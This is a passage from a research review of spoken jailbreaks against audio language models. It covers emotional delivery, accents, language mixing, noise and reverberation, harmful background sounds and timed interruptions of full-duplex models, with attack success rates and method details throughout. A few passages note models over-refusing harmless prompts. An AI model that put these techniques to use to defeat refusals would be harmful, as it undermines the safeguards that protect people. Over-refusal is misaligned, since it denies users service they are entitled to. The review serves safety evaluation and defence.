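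Trying all six deliveries made only six more requests work than a panicked delivery alone, and about half of the 95 requests never worked. If success with one delivery had been unrelated to success with another, about 84 would have worked at least once, so the same requests tended to work with several deliveries. Success also varied by subject, with at least one delivery working for 10 of 15 requests about self-harm but only 4 of 14 involving hate speech.

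GPT-4o's answers changed less. It gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests (16%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with about 2% when each request was tried once in a neutral voice. Some of that increase could come from the five extra tries, and Qian and Li don't give GPT-4o's results for each delivery. They also report six-try rates of 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8% for SALMONN. Neither percentage matches a whole number of requests out of 95, so they must come from a different number of trials or an average of several runs.

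### Does tone matter more than wording?

Qian and Li conclude that tone does change the answer. On Qwen2-Audio, neutral wording in a neutral voice got 4 harmful answers out of 95. Emotional wording in a neutral voice got 11, neutral wording in an emotional voice got 44, and emotional wording in an emotional voice got 48.

The figure of 44 is suspicious because it equals the total for all six deliveries, and no single delivery got more than 38. The emotional voice therefore seems to have had six tries per request. The neutral voice had one, and Qian and Li don't say how many the emotional wording had. If the wording also had one, its 11 successes should be compared with the 35 or 38 that anger or panic got in one try. If it had six, comparing 44 with 11 is fair. In both cases, the emotional voice had three to four times as many successes as the emotional wording.

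Qian and Li surrounded each request with words conveying urgency, anger or authority. Different wording might have worked better, as the stories in the previous section did on other models, so this result doesn't show that wording has a weak effect in general.

Li, Zhou and colleagues made the same comparison on four open models in *StyleBreak* (AAAI 2026) and got a more mixed result. They had GPT-4 rewrite 200 AdvBench requests in emotional language, and separately had a synthesiser speak the original words with different emotions. Emotional delivery raised the success rate by 9.1 percentage points on average. But emotional rewriting got 3.9 times as many answers without a stock refusal phrase, the opposite of what Qian and Li's results would suggest. Ultravox was an exception, with a success rate 21.6 points higher on average with emotional delivery than with emotional wording.

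The team then added the changes one after another on 50 new requests, allowing three tries. "Varied delivery" means a random combination of emotion, age and gender. In the last row, a small network the team had trained chose the combination for each request.

| What the model heard | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
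| Emotional wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Emotional wording, varied delivery | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Emotional wording, chosen delivery | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Varying the wording and varying the delivery each added between seven and eight points on average across the four models. For Qwen2-Audio, though, varying the delivery added only two points. In Qian and Li's experiment on the same model, adding an emotional voice to emotional wording raised the number of successes from 11 to 48 out of 95.

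### Two teams that got a different result

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, also tested Qwen2-Audio. They had a synthesiser speak all 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three strengths. They remade any emotional recording unless at least three people agreed on its emotion and strength. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the neutral recordings, 1.5% of the fearful ones and 1.2% of the angry ones. Qian and Li's rates were 40% for panic and 37% for anger.

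Stricter judging is unlikely to explain such a gap. Qwen2-Audio's answers lacked a stock refusal phrase 5.5% of the time for fearful speech and 6.9% of the time for neutral speech.

A third team also failed to find the effect. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) played Qwen2-Audio 2,497 openly harmful requests in synthetic speech, with one try each. Adding a scream lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.1%. Speeding up the recordings raised the rate by 1.1 points, whereas fast delivery with a similar increase in speed raised it by almost 30 points in Qian and Li's test.

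The three teams used different synthesisers and different sets of requests, and Feng and colleagues also typed an instruction telling the model to respond to the speech. Any of these differences could matter, but nobody has tested which one does. Qian and Li haven't released their recordings or code because the material could help attackers. They found a similar rate for panic with a small set of human recordings, so the effect may not be specific to one synthesiser. Still, the 40% figure is weak evidence about how Qwen2-Audio usually responds to a panicked speaker.

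No emotion was consistently the most dangerous across the ten models in Feng and colleagues' emotion study. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 3.3% of neutral requests and 8.0% of angry ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was highest for disgust, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for neutral speech. The smaller SALMONN model gave harmful answers less often when requests sounded fearful (21.7%) than when they sounded neutral (34.2%).

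The team's best-known finding is that moderate emotion is often more dangerous than strong emotion. Their data show that more emotion isn't always more dangerous, but they don't single out moderate emotion as the main risk. When the team compared three strengths of each model's worst emotion, medium produced the most harmful answers for five models, low for two and high for two, with a tie for the tenth. If strength made no difference, medium would still come out highest for at least five of the nine models without a tie about one time in seven. Some of the differences are also tiny. With sad speech, Qwen2-Audio gave 18 harmful answers at medium strength and 13 at high, out of 520. The largest clear difference was in the opposite direction, with MiniCPM-o giving harmful answers to 3.7% of moderately angry requests and 16.9% of very angry ones.

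### Why might a voice weaken refusals?

Earlier sections described models that receive tone of voice but respond as if they had only a transcript. Tone could still disrupt such a model's refusals, even if the model doesn't use it sensibly. Qian and Li looked for signs of this inside Qwen2-Audio, using a separate set of 200 examples.

Like Foo and Lee, they calculated a direction in the model's internal states that separates refusing from complying. Neutral speech scored +0.42, towards refusal, while fast speech scored −0.18, commanding speech −0.24 and panicked speech −0.31. They also examined one attention head, a small component that controls which parts of the input affect each other. They picked it because its activity helped distinguish harmful answers from refusals and changed in response to panic. When they replaced its activity with its activity on harmless input, the model gave fewer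 harmful answers. Random replacements made little difference.

Qian and Li call this evidence exploratory, and there are good reasons to be cautious. They give no counts for the experiment on the attention head. Commanding speech moved the model further from refusal than fast speech did, yet it produced slightly fewer harmful answers. Qian and Li also describe searching 28 layers of the model, but Cheng and colleagues plot the same model's internal states at layer 31, so one of the descriptions must be wrong.

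Those plots look different for Qwen2-Audio. Near the input, the recordings grouped by how the team had altered them. By layer 8 they had begun to group by meaning, and by layer 31 altered and unaltered versions were close together. In SALMONN-7B, which was much easier to jailbreak with altered sound, the recordings still grouped by type of alteration in the last layers. This suggests that a model will keep refusing when the sound is altered if it can discard irrelevant features of the sound before it produces an answer, but these plots, like the similar ones described earlier, don't prove it.

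If panic does weaken refusals, there are several possible reasons:

- Safety training may contain few intense voices, so the model hasn't learned to refuse in the internal states they produce. This would explain why such different deliveries all worked.
- The model may treat distress as an emergency that calls for immediate help. The high success rate for requests about self-harm fits this idea, but fast speech isn't obviously distressed.
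- An unusual sound may change which parts of the request the model attends to.
- The model may mishear some words. Qian and Li screened the recordings for this, but couldn't rule it out. Mishearing seems more likely to produce a useless answer than a harmful one.

### Speed, pitch and noise

Cheng and colleagues altered the sound in 20 ways and tested nine models. An answer counted as a success if it was at least 50 words long and a judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled it harmful. The table shows some of the results for openly harmful requests. The first row gives the success rate for unaltered speech, and the others give the change in percentage points.

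| Sound | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-7B | SALMONN-13B | MiniCPM-o | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 16.8% | 31.4% | 31.3% | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| Much louder | −4.3 | +21.3 | +20.5 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Slower | −4.4 | +13.3 | +16.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Faster | +1.1 | +14.3 | −22.9 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| Much lower pitch | −5.1 | +2.8 | +11.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Much higher pitch | −3.2 | +8.8 | +24.1 | +7.9 | +1.2 |
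| Crowd noise | −7.7 | +16.1 | +27.6 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Machine noise | −6.1 | +20.3 | +28.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| White noise | −4.6 | +7.0 | +22.3 | −4.3 | 0 |

Turning up the volume alone raised the SALMONN models' rate of harmful answers by about 20 points. Faster speech made one SALMONN model more likely to give a harmful answer and the other less likely, so speed wasn't a consistent weakness even across two sizes of the same model. SALMONN's underlying text model never had safety training, which may be why its refusals were so easy to disturb.

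Most alterations made Qwen2-Audio look safer by lowering the jailbreak success rate. That rate alone doesn't show whether the model refused more often or more of its answers were safe by accident.

The pitch results also cast doubt on the suggestion in *StyleBreak* that models resist high-pitched voices better. Li and colleagues offered this to explain why elderly voices had success rates 13.3 points higher on average than children's voices, and men's voices 8.3 points higher than women's. But in Cheng and colleagues' test, raising the pitch of a recording increased the success rate more than lowering it did for both SALMONN models, MiniCPM-o and GPT-4o-Audio. Shifting the pitch of an adult's voice doesn't turn it into a child's, so age and sex may matter for some other reason, such as how often each kind of voice appears in training.

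To save money, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio on a smaller set, apparently 262 openly harmful requests, so one request changes the result by about 0.4 points. No single alteration made a meaningful difference, and background noise added at most 1.7 points on a second set of less openly harmful requests.

That is reassuring but doesn't quite settle a concern OpenAI raised in 2024. Its GPT-4o system card cited "anecdotal evidence" that poor recordings, background noise and echoes weakened the model's safety, but gave no figures. The testers who tried GPT-4o before its release held long spoken conversations, some through the phone app, while Cheng and colleagues added one sound at a time to short, clean, synthetic requests. Noise can matter even when the request is typed, as with Voxtral in RedVox.

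### One change or the best of many

Background noise can accidentally make an assistant less likely to refuse. Attackers can also use a program that tries many alterations to the audio and keeps the one that works, which succeeds much more often in tests.

Cheng and colleagues combined changes to accent or emotion, volume, speed and background noise in 32 ways, and counted a request as successful if any version worked. The success rate against Qwen2-Audio rose from 13.3% to 48.8%, although most single alterations had lowered it. The rate rose from 31.6% to 85.1% against SALMONN-7B, and from 0.7% to 8.4% against GPT-4o-Audio. They didn't play the unaltered recording 32 times for comparison, so if the models' answers varied between attempts, some of the increase came from repetition rather than the changes in sound.

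Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their later comparison of ten open models by making each model always choose its most likely next word. Repeating a recording should then give the same answer, so any extra successes come from the alterations. Plain speech succeeded 7.1% of the time. When they tried 20 versions of each recording, altered in features such as speed, pitch, noise and echo, 22.3% of requests succeeded at least once. The models differed greatly. The rate for Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 22% to 62%, while for Qwen3-Omni the number of successful requests rose from none to one out of 100.

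The same team's search across speaking styles reached 45.8%, but it also translated requests into nine other languages. For Qwen3-Omni, the search succeeded on 24% of requests. The results don't separate the effect of the voice from that of the language.

A speaker could imitate some of these styles, but other searches, such as Hughes and colleagues' mass random alterations, produce sounds that nobody would make. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an optimisation program to find subtle distortions of timing, frequency and loudness that preserved the meaning, so its attacks are not spoken jailbreaks. It reports that even small distortions made leading models significantly less safe.

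Qian and Li ran their own versions of these methods on Qwen2-Audio. About 7,000 random alterations per request succeeded on 41.0% of requests, and 500 tries with Song and colleagues' method succeeded on 33.6%. Qian and Li's own six deliveries had reached 46.3%. That comparison relies on the panic result, which the other teams didn't find, so six ordinary voices may not beat thousands of alterations.

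Choosing the tone of voice for each attempt seems to add less when the wording is already effective. In the 30-round experiment from *Now You Hear Me*, choosing the best of several persuasive styles added only eight points to the success rate on Gemini. But an ordinary voice already succeeded so often that a large gain wasn't possible.

### When the other sound carries the harm

In the tests so far, the background sound was irrelevant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, made recordings in which harmful and harmless sounds occur together. Their test, SACRED-Bench, doesn't use optimised noise, and a human listener can hear everything in it. It has three parts:

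- In the overlapping-speech test, one voice says something harmless that provides an innocent context, while a quieter voice says something harmful.
- In the background-sound test, someone speaks harmlessly over sounds from sexual, violent or criminal videos.
- In the dialogue test, two people discuss something harmful, and a typed question asks for help with whatever they mentioned.

Success means different things in these tests. For the overlapping speech and background sounds, the team asked the model whether the recording was suitable for some purpose, such as playing it to a five-year-old, and counted a success when the model missed the problem. Only the dialogue test measured whether the model gave harmful help.

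| Model | Missed harmful overlapping speech | Missed harmful background sound | Gave a harmful answer about the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 88.6% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 99.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.3% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |

The headline success rate of about 66% against Gemini 2.5 Pro combines all three tests, so it isn't the share of requests that got a harmful answer. It also doesn't match the average of about 73% that the published sample sizes would give.

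Missing a harmful sound is still a failure, because a parent might rely on the answer and an assistant can't respond to a danger in the room that it hasn't noticed. Mishearing explains only some of the failures. In a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Pro could make out both voices in 93% of the overlapping recordings, so it must have approved at least 30% of them despite being able to hear the harmful part. The background sounds were harder, perhaps because they contained no harmful words to trigger a refusal learned from text.

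The dialogue test is closer to a jailbreak, but it changes the words as well as the sound and needs a typed question. Its success rates also seem high for reasons unrelated to audio. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the underlying requests, 58.0% succeeded as plain text, 65.0% as plain speech and 78.6% as dialogue. In the 2024 study *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, the same model gave no harmful answers to plain typed questions, even with five tries, so SACRED-Bench must contain milder requests or count more answers as harmful. The 13.6-point gain over plain speech is a better measure of what the dialogue added than the 78.6% success rate.

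Yang and colleagues also trained a guard model, a separate program that checks requests, on similar recordings. It missed 5.2% of the harmful background sounds and raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. Models can evidently learn to detect these sounds when trained on them.

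## Do accents and less-served languages weaken refusals?

Accents, other languages and mixed-language speech test different things, although studies often report them together as "multilingual" or "multi-accent" attacks. A woman from Nairobi might ask a voice assistant for something harmful in English with a Kenyan accent. A researcher could also create an artificial accent by having a synthetic voice built for Japanese read the same request. In both cases the accent changes the sounds but not the words, so a good transcription removes it. If the woman asks in Swahili instead, the words change too, and that change remains after transcription. If she mixes Swahili and English in one sentence, the model must also work out which language each word belongs to.

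In clean recordings, ordinary accents barely affect how often models refuse. Artificial accents and other languages often weaken refusals, unless the model understands so little that it can't give a harmful answer. For low-resource languages, nearly all the evidence comes from text.

### Ordinary and artificial accents

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested accents and languages on five open models a year before *DuplexJail*. All five had refused at least 94% of harmful spoken requests in VoiceBench. A computer spoke every request, including those with accents the paper calls "natural". For these, the researchers used voices trained on the English of Australia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Singapore and South Africa. For the "synthetic" accents, they had voices built for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish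 and Tamil read English text. They also translated the requests into French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The language tests used all 520 AdvBench requests and the accent tests used 400. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

The team then added sound effects. The echo repeated the audio once after a delay, while three kinds of reverberation added many overlapping reflections, like those of a room, a railway or a resonant guitar. The table averages the published success rates for the five models.

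| Speech | No effect | Echo | Room | Railway | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 2.0% | 2.5% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| English, six regional accents | 2.5% | 10.1% | 32.2% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| English, seven artificial accents | 12.8% | 20.9% | 26.7% | 26.9% | 36.3% |
| Five other European languages | 7.1% | 21.1% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Without effects, the regional accents made almost no difference. Results for the artificial accents ranged from 2.8% for the Chinese voice to 19.3% for the Japanese one. A voice built for Japanese may lack some English sounds. The paper gives transcription error rates only for the regional accents, so it's unclear how well a listener could have understood the artificial ones. An attacker who can send recordings could still choose such a voice, but the result is weak evidence of how assistants respond to people with a Japanese accent.

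The paper's most prominent accent figure depends on reverberation. With room reverberation, MERaLiON gave harmful answers to 61.3% of requests in the Kenyan accent. In clean recordings, the rate was 4.0%, slightly below the 4.9% for the American accent. Reverberation also raised the American rate, to 44.0%. The accent may have strengthened the effect, but most of the increase came from the reverberation.

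Heavy reverberation also made the speech hard to recognise. With room reverberation, the word error rate was 0.38 for American English and 1.01 for the Kenyan voice. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so added words can push it above 1. It's odd that MERaLiON would give harmful answers to most requests in recordings that a good recogniser couldn't transcribe. It may have caught enough of the words, or the judge may have flagged answers that had little to do with the request. Roh and colleagues compared the judge with human labels only for recordings with an echo, which stayed easy to transcribe.

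The echo is better evidence that accent and sound can interact. The word error rate was still low, at 0.09 for American English and 0.13 for the regional accents, but the success rate reached 10% for the regional accents while staying below 3% for American English. The figures for other languages are less certain. Four of the five Spanish results for a simulated whisper match the railway results to two decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake, and there are similar matches elsewhere. The table above therefore leaves out the whisper.

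*JALMBench* compared accents on 12 models without adding audio effects. The average success rate was 22.1% in both American and British accents, 23.8% in an Australian accent and 24.5% in an Indian one. The paper's introduction says non-American accents tend to increase success, but its discussion of the same results concludes that accents have minimal impact. The second reading fits the results better. GPT-4o-Audio, for example, gave harmful answers to eight of the 246 requests in each of three accents and to nine in the Indian one.

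Accent still had a large effect on some models. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% to about 40% in all three non-American accents, while a British accent lowered SALMONN's rate from 39% to 19%. These changes go in opposite directions, so no accent works as a general jailbreak. RedVox's human recordings don't show a general weakness either. Savoldi and colleagues found that any bias against non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant in five of eight models.

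### Weaker refusals and poorer understanding

A change of language can affect the jailbreak success rate in two opposite ways. Developers do less safety training in most languages other than English, so a model may fail to refuse a request that it understands. It may also understand fewer requests, and it can't give useful help with something it hasn't understood. In simplified form,

P(harmful answer) = u × (1 − r)

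where u is the share of requests that the model understands and r is the share of those that it refuses. Suppose a model understands 95% of harmful requests in English and refuses 95% of those. About 5% get a harmful answer. In another language it understands only 10% and refuses half of them, so the success rate is again 5%. The model looks equally safe in both languages, but many of its harmless answers in the second are safe by accident. If a later version understood 90% of requests and still refused only half, the success rate would be 45%.

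Both effects appear in the clean recordings that Roh and colleagues tested. The five models correctly answered 90% of harmless spoken common-sense questions in English but 58% to 66% in the other languages, so they evidently understood less. Yet the success rate for harmful requests rose from 2.0% in English to between 4.8% in French and 12.3% in German. If accuracy on the harmless questions approximates u, the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer rose from about 2% to 11%. This estimate is rough because understanding a question doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

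Some of the increase also occurred in text, where requests succeeded 2.4% of the time in English and 3.2% to 6.1% in the other languages. Across all six languages, the average success rate was 6.2% in speech and 3.9% in text, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio of 3.1 in the abstract is for German alone. RedVox found a similar gap between English and other languages, mostly with typed requests.

*JALMBench* seems to contradict this, because its average success rate was lower in all nine other languages than in English. But the average combines models that respond very differently:

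| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 7.8% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 26.4% | 17.1% | 6.1% | 43.1% |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5% | 39.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 22.1% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 11.1% |

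VITA-1.0 gave harmful answers to about 40% of requests in English and Chinese but almost none in Arabic or Korean. Qwen2-Audio, Gemini and GPT-4o-Audio all gave harmful answers more often in Arabic than in English. VITA-1.0 more likely misunderstood the Arabic requests than refused them, since its refusals were so weak in English and Chinese. *JALMBench* also suggests that limited training in other languages may explain the lower rates, but it can't confirm this because it doesn't count refusals and misunderstandings separately. The Arabic translations could also be faulty, since reviewers checked samples in only five of the nine languages and Arabic wasn't one of them.

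### Two languages in one sentence

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, designed a test that separates the two effects better. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects from the JailbreakBench collection. For example, a request for a business model for a fake charity is paired with one about businesses that have misused donations. They translated the requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish. For each of the ten possible pairs of these five languages, GPT-4o then combined the translations into mixed sentences, with roughly half the words from each language. A speech synthesiser read everything in a single voice, and a person fluent in all five languages checked the text and the recordings.

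Even this test doesn't fully separate language mixing from accent. The synthesiser pronounced each sentence as if it were all in its main language, so the Italian words in a mostly German sentence have a German accent. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that fluent bilingual speech sounds like this.

The judge model, GPT-4.1, sorted answers into three groups. A refusal declines the request, a jailbroken answer gives at least some help with it, and a deflection does neither, usually because it is about something else. The idea of counting deflections comes from *TukaBench* (2026), a text jailbreak test in seven African languages, where irrelevant answers are a common problem. On a sample of 180 answers, the judge's labels matched human labels 85% of the time. Most mismatches were between deflections and jailbreaks, and the judge rarely confused a jailbreak with a refusal.

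The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a jailbroken answer, for seven of the nine models individually and for all nine on average.

| Model | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
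| SALMONN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Average of all nine | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language hardly changed the success rate on average. Mixing two other languages raised it more, but the comparison is uneven because the first column includes English, usually the safest language, and the last column doesn't. The absence of English could explain the whole increase for Voxtral, but not for GPT-4o. Even if none of GPT-4o's English requests had succeeded, its average for the other four languages would have been at most 8.5%, compared with 16.8% when two of them were mixed. The same calculation leaves a clear increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3n and Qwen3-Omni. Mixing therefore seems to raise the success rate most, at least in proportion, for the models with the strongest refusals.

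Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that mixing languages weakened the refusals themselves, because the models gave more harmful answers even though they understood mixed speech less well. Across the nine models, the share of matched harmless requests that got a proper answer fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% when requests mixed two languages other than English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Poorer understanding alone should have led to fewer harmful answers, because a model can't help with a request it doesn't follow.

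This is a good argument, but understanding can be partial. A model might catch "charity" and "donations" but miss "fake", and then give an answer relevant enough to count as a jailbreak without having noticed anything to refuse. In that case, poor understanding would raise the success rate. Another of the team's experiments suggests that this can happen. When they inserted nonsense words around the dangerous ones, leaving every original word in place, the average success rate rose from 18.4% to 24.6% at the highest density. The models seldom gave the nonsense words a harmful meaning. Ceccatelli and colleagues think the models stopped recognising the dangerous terms but still understood enough of the context to help.

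Understanding speech well neither ensures that a model refuses harmful requests nor prevents it from refusing. In separate single-language comprehension tests, Voxtral, the easiest model to jailbreak, solved 73% of spoken maths problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hardest, solved 98%. SALMONN solved only 2% and was the only model that gave clearly fewer harmful answers to mixed speech. But it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, so its refusals are poor evidence that it recognised harm.

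Mixing languages in speech can reduce understanding much more than it did in SpeechJBB. *CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven speech models on factual questions in Mandarin that contained English names or technical terms. Kimi-Audio answered 80% correctly when the questions were entirely in English and 53% when they were mixed. VocalNet-ML fell from 77% to 26%. The models often misheard the English words, but part of the drop could come from the Mandarin rather than the mixing, because the comparison questions were in English.

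### Languages and dialects with little training data

SpeechJBB, RedVox and the study by Roh and colleagues all use European languages that speech models handle fairly well. Ceccatelli and colleagues chose languages in which native speakers could check every recording, and they expect larger weaknesses in languages with less safety training. The best spoken evidence from outside Europe is the test by Jain and colleagues in six Indian languages, described earlier. End-to-end models seldom refused in that test, perhaps partly because they understood the speech poorly. Spoken jailbreak tests in African languages, South-East Asian languages or Arabic dialects are hard to find.

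*PolySpeech-100* (2026) tested speech comprehension in more than 100 languages and dialects, and the 81 languages with the least data were the hardest. Gemini did far better than every other model. An open model's low jailbreak success rate in one of these languages might therefore be very weak evidence of safety, because the model may not have understood the request. Gemini is more likely to understand it, so its safety depends more on whether it refuses.

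Text studies have looked at refusals more directly. Ceccatelli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, which found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages made GPT-4 much more likely to comply. GPT-4 is now old, but some newer models show a similar weakness. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), every model except Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave safe answers less often in South-East Asian languages than in English.

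*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found both opposing effects in text. GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. But most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which lowered the attacks' success rates without making the models safer. Even Aya 101, which its developers had trained on African languages, scored only 0.28 out of 1 for comprehension in Yoruba. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that answers in African languages were more often badly written, and that a tester who ignores their quality can mistake a garbled answer for a refusal.

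A possible reason for the weaker refusals is that the request doesn't trigger the internal state that leads a model to refuse in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured that state for harmful requests in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and found that less than a tenth of the English refusal signal remained in most combinations of model and language. Literal translations and versions adapted to local culture also produced very similar internal states, and the researchers suggest that the models represented the meaning without connecting it to refusal. The similarity is weak evidence of understanding, though, because two requests that a model can't understand might also produce similar states.

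Refusals aren't always weak in less-served language varieties. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) tested seven text models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus, on 500 harmful requests in Arabic dialects. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge model agreed with a human reviewer on only 78% of a sample, but these models evidently refused most of the requests or answered them safely.

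A lower refusal rate isn't always a failure either. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that writing a prompt in a dialect, such as Singaporean English, sharply reduced refusals, from 8.2% to practically zero on political prompts. The researchers describe this as a collapse of the safeguards, but if the refused prompts were harmless, the dialect only removed over-refusals. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a clear case of over-refusal in English. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral English prompts, many of them about race or ethnicity, but none of the Swahili versions, so English speakers got the worse service. But if GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words, as the researchers suspect, it might also miss harmful requests in Swahili.

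The models that testers and developers use to detect harm also work less well in some languages. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, tested Aegis-Defensive, a text filter, on translated user messages. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, it scored 64 in English but only 23 in Bengali and Swahili. Another filter, MD-Judge, scored 92 on harmful requests in English and 50 on those that mixed several languages. It scored even lower, 37, on requests in a single language other than English, so mixing wasn't the main problem. These filters are now old, but testers working in Swahili would still need to check their judge model in Swahili before trusting the success rate.

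Jailbreak results for text also depend on the script, which a speaker doesn't choose. *IndicJR* (2026) tested jailbreaks in 12 South Asian languages and found that they worked more often in the languages' own scripts than in the Latin alphabet. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) found the opposite for Arabic. GPT-4 directly refused 92% of harmful requests in Arabic script but only 13% when the same Arabic was in Latin letters, although some of the difference came from misunderstanding and from answers that gave cautionary advice instead of a plain refusal. Neither result applies directly to end-to-end speech models, because speech has no script. In a transcription pipeline, the recogniser determines the script, which could affect whether the text model refuses.

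## What happens when a user interrupts the model?

A full-duplex model keeps listening while it answers, so a user can talk over its refusal of a harmful request. In the main published test, a well-chosen interruption raised one open model's rate of harmful answers from 6.5% to 40.3%. Most of the increase came from the words of the interruption, and a smaller part from its timing.

### Why a refusal can change direction

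A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the request and the answer so far. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal training mostly affects the first few choices. In its tests, a version of the text model Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. Forcing it to open with a stock refusal reduced the rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

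In a method called prefilling, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. As Qi and colleagues supplied more words, the share of harmful answers from models with safety training rose from almost zero to more than 50%. The example refusals used in safety training start with the refusal, so a model gets little practice at refusing once it has begun to comply.

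These models are old, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that most safety training still concentrates on the opening words of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to counter this weakness in text models by checking their internal states. Models using the method refused almost every time, even 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer.

A full-duplex model chooses each piece of its speech with probability

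P(yₜ | u≤ₜ, y<ₜ)

where yₜ is the next piece, y<ₜ is what the model has already said, and u≤ₜ is everything it has heard from the user up to that moment. In a turn-based model, u stops changing before the answer begins. Prefilling changes y, which someone with only a microphone can't do. An interruption changes u. The user can say the opening of an answer himself, and the model must then continue from a history that contains both its own "I'm sorry" and the user's unfinished explanation.

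Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, found that these models mainly predict the user's speech while listening and their own while speaking. A model that hears half a sentence may therefore already be predicting the rest. It might then finish the sentence when it next speaks, but this is a guess.

### DuplexJail

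In DuplexJail (September 2026), Roh and colleagues first tried out interrupting phrases on PersonaPlex and published results for eight. None of the phrases mentioned the request, so the same recording could follow any request. In this single run, PersonaPlex gave harmful answers to 6.2% of AdvBench requests without an interruption. Three phrases that started an explanation, or invited the model to start one, raised the rate to between 23% and 38%. An impatient demand raised it to 12%. Pleading lowered it to zero, and encouraging the model to continue lowered it to 0.4%, perhaps because the model continued its refusal. Another phrase that started an explanation lowered the rate to 1.5%, so resembling a prefilled answer isn't enough to raise it.

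The team then played the three best phrases to all four models at different moments. In some trials, the phrase came a short, fixed time after the request. In others, a program watched the model's text output and played the phrase when a stock refusal appeared. Text can run ahead of the voice in such models, as *What Did I Just Say?* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) explains. A listener might therefore not yet have heard the refusal. As controls, the team played the same phrases as soon as the request ended, or after the model had finished answering.

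The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer with the phrase that worked best on PersonaPlex. The team tried two short delays, and each figure is the higher of the two rates.

| Model and requests | No phrase | As request ends | After short delay | On refusal | After answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 37.9% |
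| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | not tested | 40.3% |
| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
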